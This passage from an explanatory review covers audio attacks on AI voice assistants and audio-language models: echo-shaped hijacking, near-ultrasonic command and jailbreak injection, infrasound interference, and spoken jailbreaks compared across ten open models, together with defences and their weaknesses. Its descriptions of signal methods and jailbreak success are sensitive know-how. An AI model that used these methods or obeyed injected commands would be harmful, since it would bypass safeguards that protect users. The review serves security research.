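Chen and colleagues gave the models every altered recording as a file, and used programming interfaces to reach the commercial services. They did not play any recordings through a loudspeaker. A real room would add its own echo to the carefully shaped one and might well spoil it. The researchers also did not test the compression that video sites and messaging apps apply to audio, although several of their scenarios depend on those services.

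Measuring stealth is more complicated when an attack is played over the air. People nearby hear the sound as it leaves the loudspeaker, while the model receives what reaches the microphone, and the perturbation may be much fainter relative to other sound at one point than at the other. *Room for Error* (2026), which simulates over-the-air attacks on a large scale, therefore proposes two forms of signal-to-noise ratio, so that researchers can assess stealth at the source separately from the effect on the victim.

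Much of the press coverage described a more powerful attack than the one Chen and colleagues tested. Futurism described a scenario in which a podcast or video playing in the background takes over a smart speaker and gives criminals access to private photos and bank accounts, using sound that is "completely undetectable to the human ear". Chen and colleagues tested no smart speakers or phones, and in their main scenario the user deliberately gives the recording to the assistant. Futurism also mentioned that the attackers needed the model's parameters, and printed a reply in which Microsoft pointed out that the researchers had tested the model directly.

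AudioHijack reshapes audible sound into something like an echo, and the paper claims only that listeners won't notice the change. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy alarmują. Niesłyszalne polecenia mogą manipulować sztuczną inteligencją*, in Polish, wrongly attributes the attack to frequencies humans can't hear. The commercial systems tested were hosted copies of open models and one close relative, and the attack succeeded on them between 14% and 65% of the time. But the same article describes the transfer to closed commercial systems as trouble-free, and Infobae calls it easy.

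Both newspapers also repeat Chen's remark that half an hour is enough to prepare the sound. The closest figure in the paper is 32 minutes, the time taken to prepare a one-minute clip for the smallest of the 13 models on two professional graphics cards. A ten-minute clip took 107 minutes.

An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), goes further and classifies the research as an incident that caused direct harm. But Chen and colleagues ran the open models on isolated machines, with placeholder addresses for the links and emails and no personal data.

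## SWhisper: speech carried by near-ultrasound

An older line of research uses sound that people cannot hear, whereas AudioHijack alters audible sound. The attacker shifts a spoken command to frequencies at or above the limit of human hearing and plays it near a phone or smart speaker, whose microphone turns it back into ordinary speech. The SWhisper attack, introduced in *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026), uses this method to deliver whole jailbreak prompts through an ordinary loudspeaker.

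These attacks exploit a weakness in the microphone. The resulting recording contains a spoken command, which the speech recogniser transcribes correctly. An attacker can therefore get a command through without gradients or knowledge of the recogniser's parameters.

### How two high tones leave a low one

An ideal microphone produces a voltage proportional to the pressure of the sound. Real microphones and their amplifiers depart slightly from this rule, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, describe the departure with a squared term:

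$$s_{\text{out}}(t)=A\,s(t)+B\,s(t)^2$$

Here *s* is the incoming sound, *A* is the normal gain and *B* is the strength of the squared term, which matters only when the sound is loud.

Suppose a loudspeaker plays two equally strong tones, one at 19 kHz and one at 20 kHz. If *a* and *b* stand for the two oscillations, the squared term contains

$$(\cos a+\cos b)^2=1+\tfrac12\cos 2a+\tfrac12\cos 2b+\cos(a+b)+\cos(a-b)$$

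The right-hand side has a constant and tones at 38 kHz, 40 kHz, 39 kHz (the sum of the two original frequencies) and 1 kHz (their difference). The recording therefore contains a 1 kHz tone that nobody played, in the middle of the frequency range of speech.

This happens because the two tones fall in and out of step 1,000 times a second, so their combined strength rises and falls at that rate. Without the squared term, the upward and downward swings of the voltage cancel out on average. Squaring makes every swing positive, so the average voltage rises each time the tones come into step. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the effect by playing high tones 2 kHz apart to two types of microphone. A 2 kHz tone appeared in the output of both.

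To send speech, an attacker replaces one of the tones with a voice shifted up in frequency. Each part of the voice then differs from the remaining tone by its original frequency, so the squared term brings the whole voice back down. The squared term also adds sounds at the differences between the voice's own frequencies. These sounds were not in the original and distort the result.

Phones have a filter that removes sound above about 20 kHz, but it comes after the microphone's membrane and amplifier, where the squaring happens. The filter removes the tones at 38, 39 and 40 kHz but leaves the one at 1 kHz, just as it would leave a 1 kHz whistle in the room. Software filtering happens even later. To prevent the attack, a filter would have to keep the high tones from reaching the membrane and amplifier.

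The squared term also limits the attack's range. When the sound's amplitude halves, the amplitude of the recovered speech falls to a quarter. Each doubling of the distance in open space therefore lowers the recovered speech by about 12 dB, compared with 6 dB for ordinary speech.

### From special equipment to ordinary loudspeakers

In August 2017, Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University reported attacks on 16 device models, including iPhones, an Amazon Echo and an Audi. Using a signal generator and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, they made Siri start a video call and switched a phone to airplane mode. The maximum attack distance ranged from 2 to 175 cm. It varied widely even among iPhones running the same assistant, which supports their view that the attack depends mainly on the audio hardware.

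The sound had to be very loud. At 10 cm, an Apple Watch recognised every command only above 106 dB, and a Samsung phone needed 114 dB. Background noise also interfered. In simulated street noise of 75 to 85 dB, the watch recognised the airplane mode command 30% of the time, compared with 100% in office noise.

In the same month, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017) reported 100% success on an Android phone at three metres and 80% on an Echo at two. Attackers can't simply keep raising the volume, because loudspeakers also have a squared term, which turns part of a strong enough signal into audible speech. Researchers later spread the signal over an array of loudspeakers and reached 7.6 metres, according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019).

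In *SurfingAttack* (February 2020), Yan, Liu and colleagues sent ultrasound through a table instead of the air. They fixed a transducer costing about five dollars to the underside, and its vibrations travelled through the tabletop to a phone lying on it. The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones and three of four types of table. It reached 30 feet (about nine metres) along the longest metal table the team could get.

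To keep the assistant's reply from giving the attack away, Yan and colleagues first sent a command that turned the phone's volume down. A microphone hidden under the table picked up the quiet answer. This let them have an assistant read out a passcode from a text message and make a fraudulent phone call.

All these attacks required somebody to bring equipment near the victim. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, August 2023) removed that requirement by using the victim's own loudspeaker. An app, website or online video plays the sound, and the microphone can be on the same device or another one nearby. Ordinary loudspeakers produce little above 22 kHz, so the attack uses 16 to 22 kHz, a band the paper calls near-ultrasound. Fitting speech into that band required a more compact signal than DolphinAttack's. The paper reports a maximum distance of 4.6 metres.

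### Sending a long prompt

The earlier attacks sent short commands such as "Turn on airplane mode", which an assistant may understand even if it misses a word. A jailbreak prompt is much longer, so distortion is more likely to ruin it. Ling and colleagues, from two Chinese universities and Microsoft, therefore tried to correct the distortion in advance.

The researchers played test tones in the 17 to 22 kHz band, recorded them on several devices under different conditions, and measured what came out at speech frequencies. They averaged the measurements and used the result to calculate how to alter a spoken message so that it would arrive close to its intended form. For example, if the loudspeaker and microphone together halve the strength of some frequencies in the voice, the attacker sends those frequencies twice as strong. The calculation also limits the boost at any frequency, because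 frequencies that barely get through would otherwise need enormous amplification.

This correction is approximate because it assumes that the output for a whole voice is the sum of the outputs for its separate tones. A squared response also creates difference tones, which arise only when two components are present together. The recordings were still clear enough to transcribe, with a word error rate between 2% and 4% in background noise.

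Ling and colleagues prepared the wording separately, using a small open text model from Meta, Google, Alibaba or Mistral AI as a surrogate. They combined a fixed set of instructions with an ending optimised on the surrogate, and restricted the search to words that a synthetic voice could pronounce. They also simulated noise and transcription errors during the search, so that the prompt would still work despite small mistakes.

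### Scores on commercial models

In the standard test, a HiVi loudspeaker faced an iPhone 14 Pro from one metre away in a quiet setting of 36 to 38 dB. The team used 50 harmful requests and two scores. The non-refusal score is the share of requests that a model did not refuse. For the second score, another language model rated how specific and convincing each answer was, and refusals counted as zero.

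| Target | Input | Non-refusal | Specific and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Air | Transcript | 0.94 | 0.925 |
| DeepSeek | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.745 |
| Grok-4 | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.740 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Sound | 0.98 | 0.813 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | Sound | 0.58 | 0.503 |

For the first three models, the table gives the best result from four surrogates. Ling and colleagues highlight the scores of 0.94 and 0.925 as their best on commercial models. Both come from GLM-4-Air, which answered 47 of the 50 requests. GLM-4-Air is a text model, so it received a transcript that an Alibaba service made from the iPhone's recording. The experiment shows that such a pipeline can be attacked, but it did not include a finished voice assistant with a wake phrase and its own noise suppression.

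The scores also depend heavily on the jailbreak's wording. When Ling and colleagues sent prompts from an older jailbreak method, AutoDAN, over the same acoustic path, its best score was 0.82 on both DeepSeek and Grok-4, higher than SWhisper's own. The word error rate is therefore a better measure of the near-ultrasonic part of the attack than the refusal rate.

A jailbreak is also an odd use for a hidden channel, because the person who wants the answer has nobody to hide the prompt from. If an attacker secretly sent the prompt to someone else's assistant, the assistant would normally read its answer aloud to that person. Ling and colleagues present jailbreaks as a case study and suggest that the channel could carry commands or prompt injections. Those would be a more serious threat, but they did not test them or say how an attacker would silence the reply.

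### Distance, angle and loudness

The attack's success hardly fell with distance. On Grok-4, the non-refusal score was 0.78 at one metre and 0.76 at four, a difference of one request in 50. Turning the loudspeaker 90 degrees away had a slightly larger effect, lowering the score to 0.70. Recordings made with a Hikvision microphone scored 0.78, the same as with the iPhone, while those made with a Redmi phone scored 0.68.

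Four metres is a surprisingly long range for this method. In open space, moving from one metre to four would make the recovered speech about 24 dB weaker. Reflections from walls reduce that loss, and a text model's answer may not change until the transcript is badly garbled. But the loudness the team reported is also hard to explain. They measured about 70 dB at one metre, 36 dB below the level at which Zhang and colleagues' most sensitive device recognised every command. Under the squared rule, the same microphone would recover speech 72 dB weaker.

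Newer microphones may respond more strongly, and the correction probably helps, but the paper does not discuss the difference. The loudspeaker may also produce some of the speech itself, too faintly for people to notice. Recording the same sound with a microphone that has almost no squared term would help separate the two causes. The team withheld the code that creates the near-ultrasonic signal to prevent misuse, and supplied stored outputs instead. Other researchers can check the scores from those outputs but would have to rebuild the signal to repeat the physical experiment.

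Ling and colleagues simulated different places by playing recordings of an office, restaurant, park and street through a second loudspeaker at 50 or 60 dB. Grok-4's non-refusal score stayed between 0.72 and 0.78. This tests the effect of background noise, but not of rooms with different echoes, and Zhang and colleagues' simulated street was at least 15 dB louder. Ling and colleagues also varied the recording device but report no comparison of loudspeakers, although they suggest an attacker could use a laptop or smart speaker.

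### Who can hear 17 kHz?

SWhisper's band starts below 20 kHz, so part of it lies within the normal range of human hearing, and whether it is inaudible depends on the listener. People lose the highest frequencies first as they age. Many teenagers can hear a 17 kHz tone that their parents cannot, and some shops have used such tones to drive teenagers away. Zhang and colleagues stayed above 20 kHz because children can still hear sound between 18 and 20 kHz.

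The listening study had 32 participants aged 21 to 63. They sat about one metre from a loudspeaker playing at around 70 dB and heard two labelled samples, one with background sound alone and one with the hidden signal added. They then decided which of the two a third sample matched. Their accuracy was between 47.5% and 52.5% for each of the five backgrounds, where guessing would give 50%.

One participant with unusually good hearing would barely change this average. If one of the 32 had answered perfectly and the rest had guessed, the expected accuracy would be 51.6%, close to the 52.1% that participants scored against the quiet background. Their ratings are stronger evidence that there was no such person. The average rating for the quiet background was 4.995 on a scale where 5 means "indistinguishable". If even one participant had consistently called the samples clearly different, the average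 could not have been above 4.875.

The study is therefore good evidence that these 32 adults did not notice the signal, but it provides no evidence about children and teenagers, who are the most likely to hear it. A 12-year-old in the household might notice a signal that the participants missed. Ling and colleagues also do not report how many participants were in their early twenties, or whether they tested anyone's hearing at 17 kHz beforehand.

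### Does the sound survive streaming?

Near-ultrasound hidden in an online video has to get through the platform's audio compression, which often discards the highest frequencies to save data because most listeners don't miss them. The sampling rate also sets a firm limit. A stream with 32,000 samples a second cannot carry anything above 16 kHz, which would remove SWhisper's band entirely, while one with 44,100 can reach about 22 kHz.

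Ling and colleagues list media played by the user as a possible way to deliver the attack, but they report no test of streaming compression. Whether the attack survives compression probably depends on the platform and the quality setting. An app with its own uncompressed sound file would avoid the problem, and Xia and colleagues list a malicious app as one route.

The same limit means an attacker must play SWhisper's signal over the air from a loudspeaker to a microphone and can't send it as a file. If a user uploads a near-ultrasonic recording to an assistant that works at 16,000 samples a second, the conversion to that rate removes the signal before it can become speech.

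### Countermeasures in hardware and software

The most direct remedy is a microphone that responds less to such sounds. Zhang and colleagues could wake an iPhone 6 Plus only from 2 cm and could not get it to accept a further command. NUIT also failed on that phone. Xia and colleagues traced this resistance to a low-gain amplifier, which weakened the squared term. They advise against copying this design, because a device with lower gain also picks up its user's voice less well. Blocking sound above 20 kHz before it reaches the membrane would help against DolphinAttack but would let through the part of SWhisper's band between 17 and 20 kHz.

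Zhang and colleagues also proposed a circuit that would detect ultrasound before the filter, calculate the speech the ultrasound was about to produce and subtract it, but they did not report a test. A tablecloth is a cheaper option for attacks through a table. SciTechDaily reports that the SurfingAttack team recommended putting the phone on one, because soft woven fabric passes on little of the vibration.

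Software can instead look for traces that the conversion leaves in the speech. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on ten recordings, and it correctly classified all 14 test recordings. But every recording was of the phrase "Hey Siri", and the attacker did not try to evade the classifier. Xia and colleagues argue that their more compact signal can evade earlier detectors that search for unusual frequencies.

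Ling and colleagues' own detector checks whether near-ultrasound accompanies the recovered speech. It made no errors in simulation, but they could not install it on commercial devices. They then examined recordings from their three devices and found that only the Redmi phone kept the near-ultrasonic part of the sound. The iPhone and the Hikvision microphone filtered it out too late to stop the attack, and this filtering removed the evidence a detector would need. The team inferred this from the recordings' frequencies and did not measure detection rates.

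Devices with several microphones or a motion sensor can compare signals, and Xia and colleagues accept that this can defeat their attack, but many existing devices lack the necessary sensors. In a pipeline, a text filter can also check the transcript. Ling and colleagues mention such filters but do not measure how well they work against SWhisper. A filter would at least receive the attacker's words, because the attack succeeds only if the recogniser transcribes them accurately.

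## Low-frequency interference below the range of hearing

People also cannot hear sounds below about 20 Hz. In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (August 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind DolphinAttack, added tones between 5 and 20 Hz to recordings and found that audio-language models understood the recordings much less well. The added tones carry no command. Security researchers call this an attack on availability because it keeps people from using a service but does not take control of it.

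In the team's scenario, an attacker plays the tones while somebody talks to an assistant. The microphone picks up both, and the assistant gives wrong answers, though nobody in the room can hear the tones. The team only simulated this, by adding the tones to recordings digitally. Sadasivan and colleagues played their disruptive noise from a real loudspeaker, but people could hear it.

### How a 10 Hz tone reaches the encoder

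A microphone can record low tones at their original frequencies, whereas near-ultrasound attacks rely on the microphone to convert the sound to other frequencies. At 16,000 samples a second, a 10 Hz tone appears in the recording as a slow wave underneath the speech, with 1,600 samples in each cycle.

Many microphones respond to these frequencies, though weakly. Zhang and colleagues cite one experiment in which a small computer microphone picked up sound from 0.5 to 20 Hz, and another in which ordinary Samsung phones recorded explosions with energy near 10 and 20 Hz. The phones weakened and distorted the signal considerably. Filters and automatic volume control can weaken it further, so the result will differ between devices.

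The software then cuts the recording into frames, typically of about 25 milliseconds. A frame of length *T* can separate frequencies only in steps of about

$$\Delta f\approx\frac{1}{T}=\frac{1}{0.025\ \text{s}}=40\ \text{Hz}$$

so the attacker's whole band fits inside the lowest step. A 10 Hz tone completes a quarter of a cycle in one frame, which therefore contains a slope instead of a wave, and some of the slope's energy spills into the frequencies of speech. If the tone is much stronger than the voice, this spill could cover quieter speech sounds. That is a plausible route to the damage, but the study did not test it.

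Zhang and colleagues also examined the model's internal workings. They propose that the tones reduce its attention to the sound and its confidence in its answers.

| | Audio questions, clean | Audio questions, attacked | Emotion, clean | Emotion, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on the audio | 4.2% | 3.7% | 7.8% | 5.3% |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.805 | 0.171 | 0.824 | 0.018 |
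| Probability of the answer chosen | 0.805 | 0.636 | 0.824 | 0.777 |

The drop in attention probably doesn't fully explain the errors. On audio questions, attention fell by only a tenth, while the probability of the correct answer fell by almost four fifths. The encoded sound also moved away from its clean version, especially for the emotion recordings. Zhang and colleagues report that these changes accompany the errors but do not claim that they cause them.

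The loss of confidence is also uneven. On the emotion task, the model's confidence in its wrong answers was nearly as high as it had been in its right ones, so a user would get little warning. The two probabilities are identical for clean sound, which suggests that the team analysed only examples the model had originally answered correctly, and that the table therefore doesn't show the average effect on all recordings.

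### One waveform for six models

Zhang and colleagues prepared their sound without using gradients. They ran ordinary recordings through Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, and used its attention patterns to estimate how long a connected stretch of speech usually lasts. They used that estimate to set when the tones switch on and off. They chose the order of the tones using statistics on how the frequencies in ordinary recordings change over time.

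They then used the same waveform on every recording and every model. Besides Qwen2.5-Omni, the targets were three open models (Qwen3-Omni, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and StepAudio2 Mini) and two closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-audio-mini and Google's Gemini-3.5-flash. The attacker doesn't need to query the closed models to prepare the sound. Qwen3-Omni is a less independent test because the team used experiments on it to choose how strong the tones are and how long they stay on.

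This transfer differs from AudioHijack's, where sounds fitted to one model sometimes worked on related models. The team used Qwen2.5-Omni for little more than estimating a length of time, and when they repeated the estimate with three other open models, the results for any dataset differed by at most half a second. The waveform contains almost nothing specific to one model, so little could fail to transfer, just as ordinary noise disturbs models that nobody has queried.

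For each dataset, the team tested 100 examples and used a separate 100 to prepare the waveform. The audio questions came from MMAU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 100 examples each on speech, everyday sounds and music. The emotion recordings came from RAVDESS, in which actors speak in different emotional tones. The table gives accuracy, and the random noise was scaled to the same strength as the low tones.

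| Model | Questions, clean | Questions, random noise | Questions, low tones | Emotion, clean | Emotion, random noise | Emotion, low tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 73.3% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 47% | 12% | 8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 74.7% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 29% | 12% | 8% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 71.7% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| StepAudio2 Mini | 70.0% | 60.7% | 56.3% | 75% | 12% | 8% |
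| GPT-audio-mini | 61.0% | 51.0% | 50.0% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 73.7% | 61.7% | 58.3% | 40% | 17% | 12% |

In the study's headline result, low tones cut StepAudio2's accuracy on the emotion task from 75% to 8%, a fall of 67 percentage points. Random noise cut it by 63 points. On the audio questions, the low tones lowered accuracy by an average of 1.2 points more than random noise did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues accept that the two do comparable damage, and argue that the low tones matter because people can't hear them.

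They also report that on Qwen3-Omni their sequence of tones did more harm than random noise, a single fixed tone or a steady sweep through the band. This is some evidence for the design, but it comes from one model, and the 8% and 12% figures in the emotion columns differ by only four recordings.

### Scores and chance

*Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli* lists eight emotions, so random guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time. With 100 recordings, a guesser would usually score between 6% and 19%. Five of the six models scored in that range under both kinds of noise. Once a model is guessing, a stronger attack can't lower its score much further, so the emotion task is poorly suited to comparing attacks this strong.

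MiniCPM-o was already in that range on clean sound, and GPT-audio-mini scored only 9%. The recordings are probably not the cause, since *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* reports high emotional validity in tests with untrained people. GPT-audio-mini's later score of 0% is also too low to be explained by guessing, which would almost never get all 100 wrong. The model may have declined to name emotions, or answered in a form that the scoring rejected. Either way, its fall from 9% to 0% is weak evidence that the attack works on a closed model. Its fall from 61% to 50% on audio questions is better evidence, as are both of Gemini's results.

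The audio questions have the opposite problem, because models can answer many of them without the audio. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the source of a "moo sound". With no audio at all, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.7% on MMAU and Qwen3-Omni 56.6%, where chance is 25%. A fall of 12 or 15 points under low tones is therefore more serious than it looks. Qwen3-Omni's 59.3% under the tones is close to its score with no audio, and by the same rough comparison, Qwen2.5-Omni lost about half of what it gains from the audio.

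That shortcut doesn't work on RAVDESS, where the actors speak the same two neutral sentences in every emotion. This probably explains why the emotion scores fell so much further. Among the audio questions, scores also fell most on those about speech, by an average of 21.5 points, compared with 9.3 for everyday sounds and 8.5 for music.

Replacing the audio with random noise may lower accuracy even more than removing it. *MMAU-Pro* (2025), a harder successor to MMAU, reports 30.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni with random noise. Foo and colleagues measured 39.3% with no audio on MMAU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, although the two sets of questions are not identical.

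### Older attacks as baselines

Zhang and colleagues also tried the sound that mutes Whisper and the 2018 attack on DeepSpeech. On audio questions, the muting sound lowered the six models' scores by 0.3 to 4 points, and the DeepSpeech attack lowered them by 2.4 to 5.4 points. Both did more harm on emotion tasks, where StepAudio2 fell from 75% to 53% with the muting sound and to 32% with the DeepSpeech attack.

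These conditions are unfavourable to both attacks. Their developers fitted them to particular speech recognisers, and the muting sound doesn't transfer even between sizes of Whisper. It is also meant to play before the speech, but Zhang and colleagues appear to have mixed it into the speech. The results therefore don't show that audio-language models resist perturbations made for those models.

*Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack on availability that makes a speech model keep generating output, much of it meaningless silence, to waste the operator's computing power. The attack uses white-box access to compute a faint perturbation for each recording. On the smaller of the paper's two main models, the average reply grew from 198 tokens to 942, and 87% of replies reached the limit of 1,024. Random noise barely changed the length, and no reply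 reached the limit. The optimisation therefore clearly matters in this attack, whereas most of the damage from the low tones seems to come from strong noise of any kind.

### How strong were the tones?

To make the comparison fair, Zhang and colleagues gave every perturbation the same root-mean-square amplitude, a measure of its average strength:

$$\text{RMS}(\delta)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\delta_n^2}$$

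The paper sets the amplitude to 4 but gives no unit and no signal-to-noise ratio. Audio software often stores samples as numbers between −1 and 1, and on that scale 4 is far more than a standard file can hold. On the other common scale, which runs to 32,767, it would be about 78 dB below the maximum, and random noise that faint could hardly reduce emotion recognition to guessing. The first scale fits the results better. If the paper used it, the tones were much stronger than the speech, and a real microphone might have overloaded.

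The team's main measure of stealth was the share of the perturbation's energy above 20 Hz. This was only 0.06% to 0.08%, compared with more than 98.9% for every other attack. But a small share of a very strong signal can still be audible, so the measure doesn't establish whether people could hear the perturbation.

In the more informative listening test, 112 students rated how noticeable the noise was, from 1 (imperceptible) to 7. Recordings with low tones averaged 1.33 and clean ones 1.17. The DeepSpeech attack was the next least noticeable, at 3.75. However, the students listened through ordinary headphones or loudspeakers, which reproduce 5 to 20 Hz poorly. They may have heard little difference because little of the added sound reached their ears.

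The test is therefore fair for altered files that people play on their own devices. It is weaker evidence about an attacker in the room, who would need equipment that can produce these frequencies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a phone or laptop loudspeaker may not be able to produce them. They point to purpose-built rotary sources, one of which researchers detected 3.8 kilometres away.

Infrasound is audible if it is loud enough. *Should Limit Values Be Set for Infrasound Caused by Wind Turbines?* puts the average hearing threshold at about 96 dB for a 10 Hz tone and 88 dB at 16 Hz. Conversation is around 60 dB, so an attacker could make a 10 Hz tone about 36 dB stronger than the speech before the average person heard it. That margin is large, but the microphone's weak response to infrasound would offset part of it.

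Some people would notice the tones at lower levels than most listeners. *On the potential sources of a low-frequency sound percept* describes a difference of about 17 dB at 31.5 Hz between the median listener and the most sensitive 1%. Longer sounds are also easier to hear, as *Temporal integration of infrasound at threshold* (Friedrich, Joost and colleagues, 2023) found for infrasound, and this attack plays its tones for seconds at a time. Testing the attack properly would require a suitable sound source, a real microphone and listeners in the same room.

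### Asking the user to repeat

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that checks how a recording's energy is spread across frequencies. If the pattern resembles that of recordings with low-frequency interference, the assistant asks the user to repeat what they said. The model then receives both recordings, with an instruction to rely only on what is consistent and intelligible in them.

When trained on a mixture of datasets, the detector caught at least 97% of the attacks, but its false alarm rate varied more. On RAVDESS, 81% of the recordings it flagged had been altered, which means about 23 false alarms per 100 clean recordings if the test set was evenly split between clean and altered recordings. Training the detector only on audiobooks raised the false alarm rate to about 69 per 100.

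Adding a clean second recording raised average accuracy under attack from 28.5% to 46.1% across the MMAU speech questions and the emotion task. The six models average 53.6% on these tasks with clean sound, so the defence recovered about 70% of the loss. But a model that discarded the attacked recording and used only the clean one should score close to 53.6%, so keeping the attacked recording seems to do more harm than good.

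Asking people to repeat themselves helps less if the tones are still playing during the second attempt. An attacker who leaves the tones on could also make the assistant keep asking, which would itself be disruptive. Asking also doesn't help with a recorded meeting or a passing noise, because nobody can repeat those.

Zhang and colleagues report that suppressing the low frequencies directly recovered less accuracy than the second recording did. This is surprising because speech has almost no energy below 20 Hz and they added the tones digitally, so a good filter should remove nearly all of what was added and bring accuracy back close to its clean level. Dompteur, the defence for Kaldi, already filtered out low frequencies, discarding everything under 200 Hz.

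The filter may have been too gentle, or enough energy may have leaked above 20 Hz to do damage. Overloading could also explain the result, because it mixes the tones with the speech in a way that no filter can undo. The study does not distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does, an ordinary filter that removes low frequencies before the encoder is still the first defence to try, and its poor result here is a reason to examine the experiment more closely.

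## Spoken jailbreaks compared on ten open models

In a spoken jailbreak, unlike in AudioHijack, the user is the attacker and changes the wording, voice or recording until the model answers a request it would normally refuse.

Researchers have reported success rates from a few per cent to 100% for spoken jailbreaks, mostly on different models and under different conditions. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues at National Taiwan University tried several kinds on the same ten open models, with the same requests and judge.

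### Why earlier success rates are hard to compare

A success rate depends on the model, the requests, the number of tries and the judge that decides whether an attack worked. Changing only the judge can make a large difference. Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, attacked five open models and passed the answers to three automatic judges. For the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, the average success rate was 46%, 59% or 75%, depending on the judge. For Phi-4-Multimodal alone, it ranged from 34% to 73%.

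The results also depend on which requests are used. With the strictest of these judges, the average success rate rose from 46% to 70% when Dingeto and colleagues switched from JailbreakBench to 23 requests from AdvBench, an older set. They think JailbreakBench is harder because it contains more direct requests for serious harm, which models refuse more readily.

Researchers also define success differently. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) counted a reply as a success if it began by agreeing, even if the model then refused. Feng and colleagues required real help with the harmful request. SWhisper's scores depended on whether vague answers lost points. Some attacks also get many more tries than others. *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) allowed 30 rounds of rewording in one experiment, so its results can't be compared with those of a single-attempt attack.

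### The same requests on ten models

Feng and colleagues converted JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, along with 100 harmless ones, into synthetic speech and gave the models only the audio files. The models ranged from three to 30 billion parameters and included Qwen3-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal and two Voxtral models. A language model graded the replies, and its labels for harmful requests agreed well with those of human annotators (0.86 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

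In attacks on the wording, the attacker can read out a jailbreak written for text models, present the request as part of a story or role-play, or hide it among harmless tasks. Attacks on the manner of speaking keep the request but change the accent, emotion, apparent age or language.

Signal attacks alter the recording, either with ordinary effects such as echo and speed changes or with a perturbation computed from gradients. Attacks on the internal representation target the encoder's features or the audio tokens. For example, an attacker can search for tokens that make the model comply and then synthesise a sound from them.

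Feng and colleagues tested the first two kinds of attack, and signal attacks that use ordinary effects. They left out attacks that use gradients or internal representations, so the table does not cover the strongest attacks available to someone with the model's parameters. The table gives average success rates over the ten models without a defence and with each of two defences.

| Attack | No defence | Guard model | Safety instruction |
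|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Text jailbreak read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Story or role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 voices | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 processed recordings | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average of the six rows | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

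Without a defence, the models answered 7.1% of harmful requests that the speaker made directly. Putting the request in a story raised this to 37.6%, about twice the rate for text jailbreaks read aloud.

The averages hide large differences between models. Voxtral-Small complied with 86% of the requests in stories, and Audio Flamingo 3 with only 5%. But when the attacker could try 20 ways of processing the recording, Audio Flamingo 3 complied with 62% of requests, compared with 1% for Qwen3-Omni. In a test that used only stories, Audio Flamingo 3 would have seemed one of the safest of the ten. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,495 spoken prompts, also found no model consistently robust across attacks.

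### How 20 weak attempts become a strong attack

The highest figure in the table, 45.8%, is for an attack that gets 20 tries at each request and counts as successful if any one of them works. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

$$P=1-(1-p)^N$$

A change of voice that rarely works can look like a powerful attack when the attacker is allowed many tries. If each try succeeds 3% of the time, the probability that all 20 fail is 0.97^20, or about 0.54, so at least one succeeds about 46% of the time.

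Real attempts are not independent. The first of the 20 recordings always used the plain voice, which worked 7.1% of the time. If each of the 20 voices had worked that often, independently of the others, at least one would have worked for 77% of requests. The actual share was lower, so either most of the other voices worked less often than the plain one, or certain requests failed in nearly every voice. Both explanations are plausible, and the totals are not enough to tell them apart.

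The comparison with stories is also uneven, because the story attack had only one try. An attacker with 20 different stories might do much better than 37.6%, but Feng and colleagues did not test this.

"Voices" is also an imprecise term for what changed between tries, because the attack translated requests into nine other languages. Only 283 of its 2,000 recordings were in English. Some of its success may therefore come from weaker safety training in the other languages, which an attacker could exploit just as well in writing. Feng and colleagues listed the features of the successful recordings but did not measure each feature's effect separately.

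The models always chose the most likely next token, so playing the same recording again should have produced the same answer. The extra successes therefore came from changes to the recording rather than from random sampling.

Trying 20 voices took about 75 seconds per request, including speech synthesis, compared with 12 seconds for a story and three for a plain request. Feng and colleagues therefore consider the story the more practical attack. But 75 seconds is a short wait for someone determined to get an answer. A bigger obstacle may be that a service can notice a user who makes the same forbidden request 20 times.

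### Stories and tones of voice on commercial models

Yu and colleagues tested story-based jailbreaks on two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and on the open model Qwen2.5-Omni. They took an existing text jailbreak that places the request inside several layers of fiction, and used a speech synthesiser to read it aloud in a neutral voice and in five persuasive tones, including authoritative and warm ones.

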